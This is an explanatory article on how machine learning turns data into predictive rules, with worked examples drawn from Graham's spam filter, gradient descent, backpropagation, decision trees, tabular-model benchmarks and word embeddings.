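# How machine learning turns data into predictive rules that nobody wrote

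## How does a learned rule differ from a written one?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers get their rules from data. In ordinary programming, a person works out how an input should lead to an output and writes down the steps, whereas in machine learning, a person writes a procedure that fits a rule to examples. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph or the counts of words in an email, and produces other numbers that stand for a prediction or an action. Spam filters, speech recognition and chatbots all depend on such models.

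### One spam filter, built twice

The programmer Paul Graham (2002) describes in *A Plan for Spam* how he spent about six months writing spam-filter rules by hand. Easy rules did well. Treating any email that contained the word "click" as spam caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail. But the last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, he lost more good emails.

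Then he tried counting. He took about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 good ones, and his program counted how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts it gave every word a probability:

p = b / (b + g)

where b is the word's count in the spam divided by the number of spam emails, and g is twice its count in the good mail divided by the number of good emails. (Graham added the doubling to protect good mail.) A word that occurs 400 times in the spam and 20 times in the good mail has b = 0.1 and g = 0.01, so p is about 0.91. When a new email arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. If the combined figure is above 0.9, the email is spam.

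The calculation is easier to picture as a sum. A word with spam probability p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. The filter adds up the fifteen weights and marks the email as spam if the total is above ln 9, or about 2.2. In Graham's mail, "sexy" had a probability of 0.99, which gives it a weight of 4.6. "Describe" had never occurred in his spam, so it got a probability of 0.01 and a weight of −4.6.

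Graham reports that this filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no good mail. These figures come from one man's mail, and he compared the filter with his own earlier attempt, so they don't settle how good hand-written filters can get. But the filter did learn its rule from the mail. Graham never decided that "describe" should count in an email's favour, and the filter also used signs of spam that he had not thought of. The token "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, turned out to be as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term. Graham's later essay *Will Filters Kill Spam?* adds "modalities", a word common in Nigerian scam letters.

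### The learning algorithm and the model

Graham's mail filter involves two algorithms, which people often don't distinguish when they talk about "the algorithm". The learning algorithm, which Graham wrote in a few lines, counts words and turns the counts into probabilities. The model, which sorts the mail, is the table of word probabilities together with the formula that combines them. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* describes the whole field as "using algorithms to automatically improve the performance of other algorithms".

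Graham built many of his own choices into the learning algorithm. Partly by trial and error, he decided what counts as a word, gave never-seen words a spam probability of 0.4, and kept the other words' probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. But someone who wants to know why a particular email was filtered out has to look at the table of word probabilities, and then at the mail used to calculate them, because the answer isn't in the code.

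A model's *predictors*, or features, are the pieces of input it uses to predict, which here are the words. The *target* is what it predicts, in this case spam or not spam. A *label* is a target attached to an example, and Graham supplied his labels by sorting his mail. During *training*, the learning algorithm sets numbers called *parameters*, or weights.

Graham's program got its parameters in one pass of counting. Most learning algorithms start from poor parameters and improve them, and for that they need a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The crudest loss for a spam filter is the number of emails it misfiles. Graham, though, thought that for most users losing a good email is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. Someone who agreed could use this instead:

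loss = spams missed + 10 × good emails blocked

If the 10 were changed to a 1, the same emails might well produce a different filter. During training, the model makes predictions, the loss measures their error, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, usually by a method called gradient descent. These steps then repeat.

A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a model could achieve it by storing every example and its label. So researchers fit the model to the *training data* and measure its errors on *test data* that they kept out of the fitting. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls such a split from his years as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The researchers had seven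 years of records, with more than 450 weather variables. They fitted their equations to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The final equation raised too many false alarms. Breiman counts the project as a failure, though the researchers discovered the problem before anyone relied on the forecasts.

### Correlation, and a case where it hides

A learning algorithm picks up correlations between predictors and target from examples. Statisticians often use "correlation" only for straight-line relations, such as taller people tending to weigh more. From here on, it means any statistical dependence, so predictors and target are correlated if knowing the predictors changes the probabilities of the target. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and y is x squared. The straight-line correlation is zero because y falls as x goes from −1 to 0, then rises by the same amount as x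 goes from 0 to 1. But x and y are still correlated in the broad sense, because anyone who knows x knows y.

Even in that sense, every predictor can be uncorrelated with the target when considered alone. Exclusive-or, an operation of digital logic, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose two independent fair coin flips set the inputs. If the first input is 0, the output equals the second input; if the first is 1, the output is the opposite of the second. Either way the output is 1 with probability one half, so the first input alone doesn't help predict the output, and by symmetry neither does the second. Together they determine the output completely. A learning algorithm that checked predictors one at a time and dropped those uncorrelated with the target would discard both inputs and miss a perfect rule.

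A running total like Graham's can't represent exclusive-or either, whatever the weights. Suppose the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b must be positive when the output is 1 and zero or negative when the output is 0.

- Inputs (0, 0) require b ≤ 0.
- Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0.
- Adding those two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0.

The score for (1, 1) therefore comes out positive, and it should not.

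Email has milder cases of the same problem. In Graham's table, "offers" had a spam probability of 0.96. He had not yet tried filtering on pairs of words, but he guessed that "special offers" would get 0.99 and "approach offers" (as in "this approach offers") 0.1 or less. One solution is to give the learning algorithm the combination as a separate predictor. With the product x₁x₂ included, exclusive-or can be written as the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. But the number of predictors grows quickly. By Breiman's count, 30 become about 40,000 once you include all products of up to four of them.

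### Neural networks and language models

A neural network forms combinations of its inputs that nobody listed. It is built from units, each of which adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear step, very often replacing negative numbers with zero, written max(0, z). The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

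The nonlinear step looks trivial, but everything depends on it. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without that step a hundred layers could do no more than one. With it, two units are enough for exclusive-or:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | output = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
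| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These weights are easy to choose by hand because the answer is known in advance. In training, the learning algorithm has to find weights that work, and they may well differ from these.

A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, is a neural network with many layers that predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The network receives the text so far as lists of numbers, one list for each token. Its layers include steps, called attention, that bring in information from earlier tokens. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to write whole paragraphs. Quanta Magazine puts the number of parameters in the billions or even trillions. The network differs from Graham's table in more than size.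 Each number in the table belongs to one word, and anyone can look it up, whereas a single weight in a network takes part in processing many different inputs and usually has no such plain meaning.

Researchers sort machine learning into three kinds, by where the target or score comes from. In supervised learning, each example comes with a label, as Graham's sorted emails did. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the algorithm finds structure in the data, such as groups of similar customers. Language models learn in a similar way, but with the next token in the text as the target. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a score for what it does, such as a reward for winning a game, but isn't shown what it should have done.

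### From checkers to the two cultures

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine play were enough for a computer to learn to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of terms, each measuring a feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel supplied a list of 38 terms, 16 of which were in use at any time, and the program found their signs and weights.

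The program adjusted its weights by comparing the score it had given a position earlier in the game with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the terms that had raised the earlier score deserved more weight. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of the difference between the two scores, and set the weights from those correlations. When a term repeatedly had the weakest correlation, the program returned it to the reserve list and replaced it with another.

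The program played extremely badly at the start of a first series of 28 games, but by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel reported that the learning was erratic, with at least 20 different terms having the largest weight at some point. After the series, the program still could not win a certain ending with two kings against one.

Samuel also stated which parts of the program he had set himself. He fixed the sign of one further term, the advantage in pieces, because with the sign reversed the program would get better at "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose. He regarded that term as part of the instructions that defined the task. He also wrote the list of terms, since he knew of no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He encountered the exclusive-or problem too, and added terms that joined two simple ones by "and" and "not" to catch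 interactions. Covering every pair of his 27 simple terms would have taken 1,404 of these, so he used only a handful. He thought neural networks, which later removed much of this handwork, were a long way from practical use.

By the 1990s, computer scientists widely used networks and other flexible methods, but statisticians used them much less. The statistician Robert Kass writes in *The Two Cultures* (2021) that the computer scientists "largely ignored traditional statistics, and plunged ahead with inventive methods", often with success. Breiman had worked on both sides, and his 2001 paper attacked his own profession. He described nature as a box, with predictors going in and responses coming out. Statisticians in the data modelling culture assume an equation for the inside of the box, typically a weighted sum plus random noise, then estimate its parameters and interpret them as facts about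 the world. People in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on test data. Breiman estimated, without a survey, that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

He objected that conclusions drawn from an assumed equation describe the equation, and may be wrong about nature if the equation fits badly. He supported the other approach with results from two kinds of model. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest grows many slightly different trees and takes a majority vote among them. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets he compared. In recognising letters of the alphabet, the error rate fell from 12.4% with the tree to 3.4% with the forest.

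Some of Breiman's evidence suggests that it is hard to learn how nature works from a good predictor. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. He still thought that an accurate model could yield better information about nature than a simple equation that fits badly, but he acknowledged that it was hard to interpret. For interpretability, he gave single trees an A+ and forests an F. He advised finding an accurate model first and then trying to understand it.

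## How do labelled examples become a predictive rule?

In supervised learning, the learning algorithm looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the labelled examples. With n examples, each with an input x and a label y, it tries to make this number as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here f is the model, θ (theta) stands for all its parameters, and L is the loss on a single example. Statisticians call this method *empirical risk minimisation*. The risk is the expected loss on new cases, which nobody can compute, so the algorithm minimises the average loss over the examples it has. Why a low average should carry over to new cases is a separate question. The formula also treats every label as correct, even when it is wrong.

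### A line through three points

Take three examples, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), where the first number is the predictor and the second is the target. The model is a straight line, a + bx, so θ consists of the intercept a and the slope b. The loss is the squared error, (y − a − bx)².

At the lowest average loss, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero. For a, this means that the errors add up to zero, so the best line passes through the point of averages, (2, 3.33). For b, it means that

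b = sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) / sum of (x − mean x)²

| x | y | x − 2 | y − 3.33 | product | (x − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 |

The products add up to 3 and the squares to 2, so b = 1.5 and a = 3.33 − 1.5 × 2 = 0.33. The best line is y = 0.33 + 1.5x, with an average squared error of about 0.06.

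The correlation coefficient, the usual measure of a straight-line relation, comes from the same sums. The squared deviations of y add up to 4.67, so the coefficient is 3 / √(2 × 4.67) = 0.98. The spread of y is √(4.67 / 2) = 1.53 times the spread of x, and multiplying the two gives the slope, 0.98 × 1.53 = 1.5. The slope stored as a parameter in this model is therefore the correlation coefficient converted into the units of the target.

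With more predictors, the same method gives each one a weight. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) derives a formula for these weights that uses only the average of each variable and the average product of each pair of variables. Two data sets with the same averages therefore give the same weights, even if they differ in other ways. But each weight also depends on how the predictors correlate with one another, so a predictor's weight can have the opposite sign to its correlation with the target.

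### Gradient descent

Most models have no formula for the best parameters, so the learning algorithm has to search for them. Hanada compares the search to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and then stopping it.

For the three points, start with a = 0 and b = 0. The line predicts 0 everywhere, so the errors are 2, 3 and 5, and the average squared error is (4 + 9 + 25) / 3 = 12.67. The derivatives of this loss are

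- for the slope, −(2/3) × (1×2 + 2×3 + 3×5) = −15.33
- for the intercept, −(2/3) × (2 + 3 + 5) = −6.67

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either the slope or the intercept slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies each derivative by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, the slope becomes 0.77 and the intercept 0.33, and the loss falls to 2.57.

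By coincidence, the intercept already equals its final value, but the slope is still too low, so the next step raises both numbers, to 1.11 and 0.48. The intercept comes back down later, and after 300 steps both are within 0.01 of the best line's values. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step would overshoot so far that the loss would rise to 18.78.

### What the loss makes a model store

Suppose that three flats with identical descriptions sold for 200,000, 220,000 and 300,000 euros. A model that receives only the description has to give all three the same prediction, c. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

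average of (y − c)² = average of (y − mean)² + (mean − c)²

Only the second part depends on c, and it is zero when c is the mean price, 240,000. Minimising squared error therefore pulls a model's prediction towards the average target for each input, even if no flat sold for that amount. If the loss were the plain distance between price and prediction, the best prediction would be the middle price, 220,000. Going one euro higher would bring the prediction closer to one price and further from two.

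For yes-or-no targets, the usual choice is *log loss*. If p is the predicted probability of spam, the loss is −ln p when the email is spam and −ln(1 − p) when it isn't. Say 10 training emails contain a certain word, and 7 of them are spam. A model that looks only at this word has an average loss on them of

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The derivative, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7. The best prediction is simply the frequency of spam among emails with that word. The loss there is 0.61, against 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 0.76 for p = 0.9. At p = 0.99 it is 1.39, so being overconfident costs more than having no opinion. Hanada proves the general result, for any number of categories: log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. (Graham's formula would give this word only 0.54 if his two piles were equally large, because he counted good mail double.)

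Both losses follow from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In Hanada's example, a coin lands heads 17 times in 20. If the probability of heads is p, the chance of this result is 1140 p¹⁷(1 − p)³, which is highest at p = 0.85. Maximising that chance is the same as minimising log loss. For numerical targets whose errors follow a bell curve of constant width, it is the same as minimising squared error. Values of p between about 0.7 and 0.95 also fit the 20 coin tosses reasonably well, and ten emails would leave an even wider range of plausible frequencies.

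A loss that only counted misfiled emails would store much less information. Any p above 0.5 sends all ten emails to the spam folder and makes three mistakes, so this loss is the same for 0.7 and 0.95. Gradient descent also can't use it, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, which makes the derivative zero almost everywhere.

These results describe the best possible prediction for each input, but a model can make that prediction only if its form allows it. The line above predicts 3.33 at x = 2, although the only label there is 3, because a line has only two parameters and can't pass through all three of these points.

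### Backpropagation in a small network

In a neural network, a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the later layers. Backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight by starting at the loss and multiplying the effects backwards, layer by layer. It applies the chain rule of calculus in an order that avoids computing any product twice.

The exclusive-or network in the previous section has two hidden units between its input and output, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose the weight on h₂ were −1 instead of −2. The network would still get three of the four inputs right, but for (1, 1) it would give 1 when the target is 0.

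1. Run the network forward on (1, 1). This gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and an output of 1, so the squared error is 1.
2. Take the derivative of the squared error with respect to the output, which is 2 × (1 − 0) = 2.
3. Multiply by the value of each hidden unit to get the derivatives for the output weights. They are 2 × 2 = 4 for the weight on h₁ and 2 × 1 = 2 for the weight on h₂.
4. Multiply the 2 from step 2 by each output weight to get the derivatives for the hidden units themselves, 2 × 1 = 2 for h₁ and 2 × (−1) = −2 for h₂. A higher h₂ would lower the loss. (If a unit's weighted sum had been negative, its derivative would be zero, and this example would not change the weights leading into it.)
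5. Multiply by the inputs, which are both 1, to get the derivatives for the weights into the hidden units. They are 2 for both weights into h₁ and −2 for both weights into h₂. The constants get the same values as the weights beside them.

One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 changes the output weights to 0.8 and −1.1, lowers the weights into h₁ to 0.9, and raises those into h₂ to 1.1. The constants move from 0 to −0.1 and from −1 to −0.9. For (1, 1), the network now gives −0.07, which is almost right. But for (1, 0) and (0, 1), its output falls from the correct 1 to 0.42. The average loss over the four inputs still falls, from 0.25 to 0.17, but a step that improves the prediction for one example can make others worse. So in practice the algorithm averages the derivatives over many examples before each step, usually a small random batch of the training data.

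A bigger network needs more multiplications of the same kind. The alternative to backpropagation would be to nudge each parameter in turn and rerun the network to measure the change in the loss. Hanada points out that this takes about a million runs for a million parameters, whereas backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

### Predictors that nobody listed

For these inputs, h₂ is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so it can replace the product x₁x₂, which a person would otherwise have to add. The example above started with h₂ in place, but Hanada trained a similar network, also with two hidden units, from random weights for 100,000 steps. The network learned exclusive-or in about one of every three or four attempts. When it succeeded, its hidden units had become useful combinations of the inputs that nobody had specified. Training can fail because a network's loss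 can have many dips, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. When fitting a line, the loss has a single lowest point.

A theorem shows that a network with one layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, if it has enough units. Hanada notes that the theorem guarantees only that good weights exist, and leaves open how many units the network needs and whether gradient descent will find those weights. Networks are practical because their hidden units adapt to the target. In a network that classifies animal pictures, useful units might respond to edges, fur textures or the shape of an ear.

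Hanada also used a very narrow network to classify images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but each of the two hidden layers has only four units, so the network has to tell ten digits apart using just four numbers. It still classified more than 80% of the images correctly, though fewer than 60% of the fives. Learned predictors don't guarantee a better model, since a plain weighted sum of the pixels for each digit gets about 90%. Networks with a few hundred hidden units reach 95 to 98%.

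### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree also builds its own combinations of predictors, but in a way that people can read. The learning algorithm tries every predictor and every threshold, and keeps the question that lowers the loss most. It then does the same within each of the two groups. For the three points there are two places to split:

- Between 1 and 2, the groups have labels {2} and {3, 5}. Predicting each group's average gives an average squared error of 0.67.
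- Between 2 and 3, the groups are {2, 3} and {5}, and the error is 0.17.

The algorithm chooses the split with the lower error, which gives the rule "if x is below 2.5, predict 2.5; otherwise predict 5". Each end of the tree, or leaf, explicitly stores a conditional average. In a spam filter, a leaf with 10 emails, 7 of them spam, would store 0.7. With the data here, one more split would give each example its own leaf and reduce the training error to zero. The tree also differs from the line outside the range of the training data. At x = 10, the line predicts 15.33, and the tree still predicts 5.

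Choosing one question at a time can fail on exclusive-or, because no first question lowers the loss. An algorithm that requires each split to lower the loss would make no splits. If it splits on either input anyway, asking about the other input then solves the problem.

Single trees are often inaccurate, as Breiman's comparison with random forests showed. *Boosting*, another way to combine trees, adds them one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The tree above leaves errors of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The best single split for these errors is between 1 and 2, which subtracts 0.5 from the prediction on the left and adds 0.25 to those on the right. Together the two trees predict 2, 2.75 and 5.25, and the average squared error drops from 0.17 to 0.04. Popular programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost add up a hundred trees or more, usually scaling down each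 tree's contribution, so nobody can read the resulting rule as a list of questions.

### Trees and networks on tables, 2025–2026

For years, boosted trees were the standard choice for tabular data, meaning data laid out like a spreadsheet, with a row for each case and a column for each predictor. They train quickly and handle untidy columns well. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tree's splits depend only on the order of the values, so a few enormous incomes in a column do little harm.

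By 2025 boosted trees had largely lost this lead. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets, which they chose by hand from 1,053. When they tuned each model's settings and combined several tuned versions, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees. Tabular foundation models, a newer type of network, did best on small data sets.

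A tabular foundation model uses labelled examples to determine its predictions without changing its weights. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) describes how the best-known one, TabPFN, works. Its makers train it once, on a huge collection of artificial tables. For each new table, the user then enters the labelled rows as input, together with the rows that need predictions.

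These models now lead the TabArena ranking by a wide margin. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 entries, with its own model in 11th place. Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model, has 1,957 points and TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859. The best conventional network, RealMLP, has 1,476, and the best tree ensemble, LightGBM, is 25th with 1,411. These ratings imply that LightGBM would lose to Kumo-Tabular about 96% of the time and to RealMLP about 59% of the time.

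But TabArena contains mostly small and medium-sized tables, and its test rows are a random sample of the same data. For *Beyond IID* (2026), Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues assembled 142 data sets that include harder cases, such as predicting for a hospital that is missing from the training data. The foundation models they tested did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned trees and conventional networks beat them on larger tables and on new groups such as that hospital. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, so they had no obvious motive to find this. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newer version ranks first on these data sets overall, but tuned conventional networks still do best on the large tables, on new groups and on predictions for later dates. Trees also come closer to the top on these data sets than on TabArena. In the classification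 tasks, Cheng and colleagues give Kumo-Tabular 1,405 points and CatBoost, the best tree ensemble, 1,169, which implies that CatBoost would beat Kumo-Tabular about one time in five.

The model that ranks best on average may not be the best for a particular table. Jiang and colleagues compared models on 1,815 data sets and found that boosted trees came first on 31.6%, conventional networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. They used an older TabPFN and left every model at its standard settings, so today's foundation models would probably win more often. Still, in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost outperformed the more recent TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, though it did worse on diabetes and heart-disease data. Jiang and colleagues recommend trying boosted trees as a quick first check before developing a more complex model.

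## How can a model learn prediction from data without labels?

Graham had to sort about 8,000 emails before his program could learn from them. Most text, photographs and records come without labels, but their parts are still related to one another. A learning algorithm can summarise those relationships, or it can hide part of the data and learn to predict the hidden part from the rest.

### Clustering and principal components

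Clustering puts examples with similar inputs into groups. A common method, k-means, starts from a few guessed centres. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. If a shop's customers fall into one group that buys nappies and baby food and another that buys neither, the groups summarise a correlation between the two products. Someone who knows that a customer buys nappies can use this to work out the customer's group and guess that they also buy baby food.

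Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the examples vary most. For the three points of the previous section, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), this is a line through the point of averages with a slope of 1.54, and 99% of the variance lies along it. A single number, the position along the line, can therefore replace both coordinates with little loss. The slope differs slightly from the 1.5 found earlier because PCA has no target, so it minimises the perpendicular distances from the points to the line rather than the errors in y. If the two variables had equal spread and no straight-line correlation, every direction would hold half of the variance, and replacing both coordinates with one number would lose the other half.

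A neural network can learn the same summary. An autoencoder is a network that copies its input to its output through a narrow middle layer, so it has to compress the input. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) points out that an autoencoder without nonlinear steps, trained on squared error, learns the same subspace as PCA. If the middle layer has one unit, that subspace is the same line PCA finds. Because the input is also the target, gradient descent works as before without labels.

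### Predicting the next word by counting

In *self-supervision*, a model learns to predict one part of the data from another. A program can black out a patch of a photograph, or remove a word from a sentence, and train a model to fill it in. A language model learns to predict the next token, so if each word is one token, a text of 1,000 words supplies 999 examples that nobody had to label. The loss is again log loss, applied to the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

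The simplest such model is a table of counts. Take three sentences as the training data:

- the cat chased the mouse
- the dog chased the cat
- the cat slept

A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it. Its parameters are the frequencies with which each word follows another:

| Word | Followed by | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat (3 times), dog (1), mouse (1) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
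| cat | chased (1), slept (1), end of sentence (1) | 0.33 each |
| chased | the (2) | 1 |
| dog | chased (1) | 1 |
| mouse, slept | end of sentence (1 each) | 1 |

If a model uses only one word to make each prediction, no other numbers give a lower average log loss on these sentences, for the same reason that 0.7 was the best prediction for the ten emails. But the table predicts English poorly. It gives "the cat chased the cat chased the cat slept" a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008, because every pair of neighbouring words in it occurs in these sentences. It gives "the dog slept" a probability of zero because "slept" never follows "dog" in them.

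A longer context would help with the first problem. An n-gram model predicts from the previous n − 1 words, so a bigram model has n = 2. Hanada gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A 3-gram model predicts the next word from only "city in", without "London". Counting should work perfectly if n could be as long as several pages and the training text contained every reasonable sentence many times, but no such text exists. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ sequences of five words, and a collection of ten trillion words contains at most one in ten million of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but Hanada notes that even a reasonable sentence typed into Google usually has no exact match. He puts the practical limit at n = 4 or 5.

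One remedy is to *back off*. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) defines this as dropping the oldest word from a context that has never occurred and looking up the shorter context, repeating as needed down to plain word frequencies. Count tables with such repairs are still useful. The method in *The COUNT* (2026) looks up the most frequent continuations of the recent tokens and gives them to a language model as an extra input. But backing off does not help with "the dog slept", because "dog" is in the table. The table cannot represent that dogs and cats are alike, even though both words follow "the" and come before "chased".

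Neural networks do generalise in this way. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on strings built from artificial word categories. In these strings, only one subcategory of the Q words ever followed a certain beginning. After 15,000 training steps, the model rated some Q words from the other subcategories as more likely to follow that beginning than some that had occurred there. It never did so for words from the other main categories, which had also never followed that beginning in the training data. The predictions about Q words were mistakes under the rules of the artificial language, but the same kind of generalisation would give "the dog slept" a reasonable probability.

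### What word embeddings store

A model can treat similar words alike by representing each word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and learning these numbers from text. Such methods depend on the distributional hypothesis, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Bengio and colleagues showed in 2003 that learning embeddings together with a neural language model reduces the problem of too many possible word sequences.

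Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns only embeddings. It takes pairs of words that occur near each other in text, and other pairs drawn at random. For each pair, it multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Training raises this sum for the nearby pairs and lowers it for the random ones.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what such training stores. The answer starts with a table that has one entry for every pair of words, i and j:

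M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair among all pairs of nearby words. Suppose that the words have frequencies 0.01 and 0.02. If they occurred independently, they would make up 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the pairs, and M would be 0. If they actually make up 0.001, then

M = (0.001 − 0.0002) / (½ × 0.0012) = 0.0008 / 0.0006 = 1.33

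Two words that never occur near each other get −2, and no pair can get more than 2.

Embeddings are much too small to store every entry in this table. For 10,000 words, the table has 100 million entries, while embeddings with 200 numbers per word contain only 2 million numbers. They can still reproduce much of the table because its entries follow patterns. For example, M might be 1 between "ski" and "snow" and between "beach" and "sand", −1 between a winter word and a summer word, and 1 for each word with itself. One number per word is then enough. If "ski" and "snow" get 1 and the other two get −1, the product of any two words' numbers is their entry in M. A real table needs many such patterns, some stronger than others. Karkada and colleagues proved that training on a simplified version of word2vec's loss stores the strongest patterns, as many as there are numbers in each word's embedding,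 and learns them roughly one at a time, strongest first. Finding these patterns is the same kind of calculation as PCA.

They trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The words closest to the strongest pattern were names typical of biographies, such as "jones", "scott" and "gary". The second pattern concerned government and the third geography, but by the hundredth the words had no obvious theme. Since the proof covers only the simplified loss, they also compared the results with word2vec. On a standard test of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", word2vec got 68.0% right and the simplified version 65.1%. Embeddings calculated directly from the table M, without gradient descent, got 66.3%. An older table, the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ, got only 8.4% when they compressed it in the same way. Its entries approach minus infinity for pairs of words that rarely appear together,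 and the compression wastes most of its capacity on those pairs.

The model completes an analogy by taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man", adding "woman" and finding the nearest word. Earlier experiments found that this still works after every co-occurrence of the word pairs involved, such as "king" and "queen", is removed from the training text. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski and Bahri, 2025) reproduces this result in a mathematical model in which each word has attributes, such as male or royal, that affect how often it occurs near other words. "Queen" still appears near "throne" and "her", and those pairs are enough to position its embedding.

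### Why the months form a circle

Researchers have found that language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain the circle from the counts alone in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They built the table M for the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia, from 2.72 billion tokens. The entry for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For instance, the entry for December and January is about the same as the entry for June and July.

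An example with invented numbers helps show why this produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring months, 0.2 for months two apart, and 0 for all other pairs. A pattern gives each month a number. We test a pattern by replacing each month's number with a weighted sum of all twelve, using that month's entries in M as the weights. If the result is the original pattern multiplied by a constant, an embedding can store the pattern, and the constant is the pattern's strength.

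Waves that fit into the year a whole number of times pass the test. The weighted sum adds up copies of the wave shifted by a month or two, and adding shifted copies of a wave gives another wave of the same length. The shifts forwards and backwards have equal weights, so the peak stays where it was. For a wave with one peak a year, the peak month has the value 1, its neighbours 0.87 and the months two away 0.5. The strength is therefore

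1 + 0.6 × (0.87 + 0.87) + 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2.24

For two peaks a year it is 1.4, and for three it is 0.6. Slow waves are stronger because they give similar numbers to neighbouring months, which have similar entries in the table. In a fast wave, neighbours partly cancel out. (A pattern with the same number for every month is stronger still, but it doesn't tell the months apart, and subtracting the average removes it.)

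A once-a-year wave can peak in any month with equal strength, so it takes up two dimensions of the embedding, for example one for a wave that peaks in January and one for a wave that peaks in April. With these waves as coordinates, January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), and the other months lie between them on a circle. Splitting a pattern into waves in this way is called Fourier analysis.

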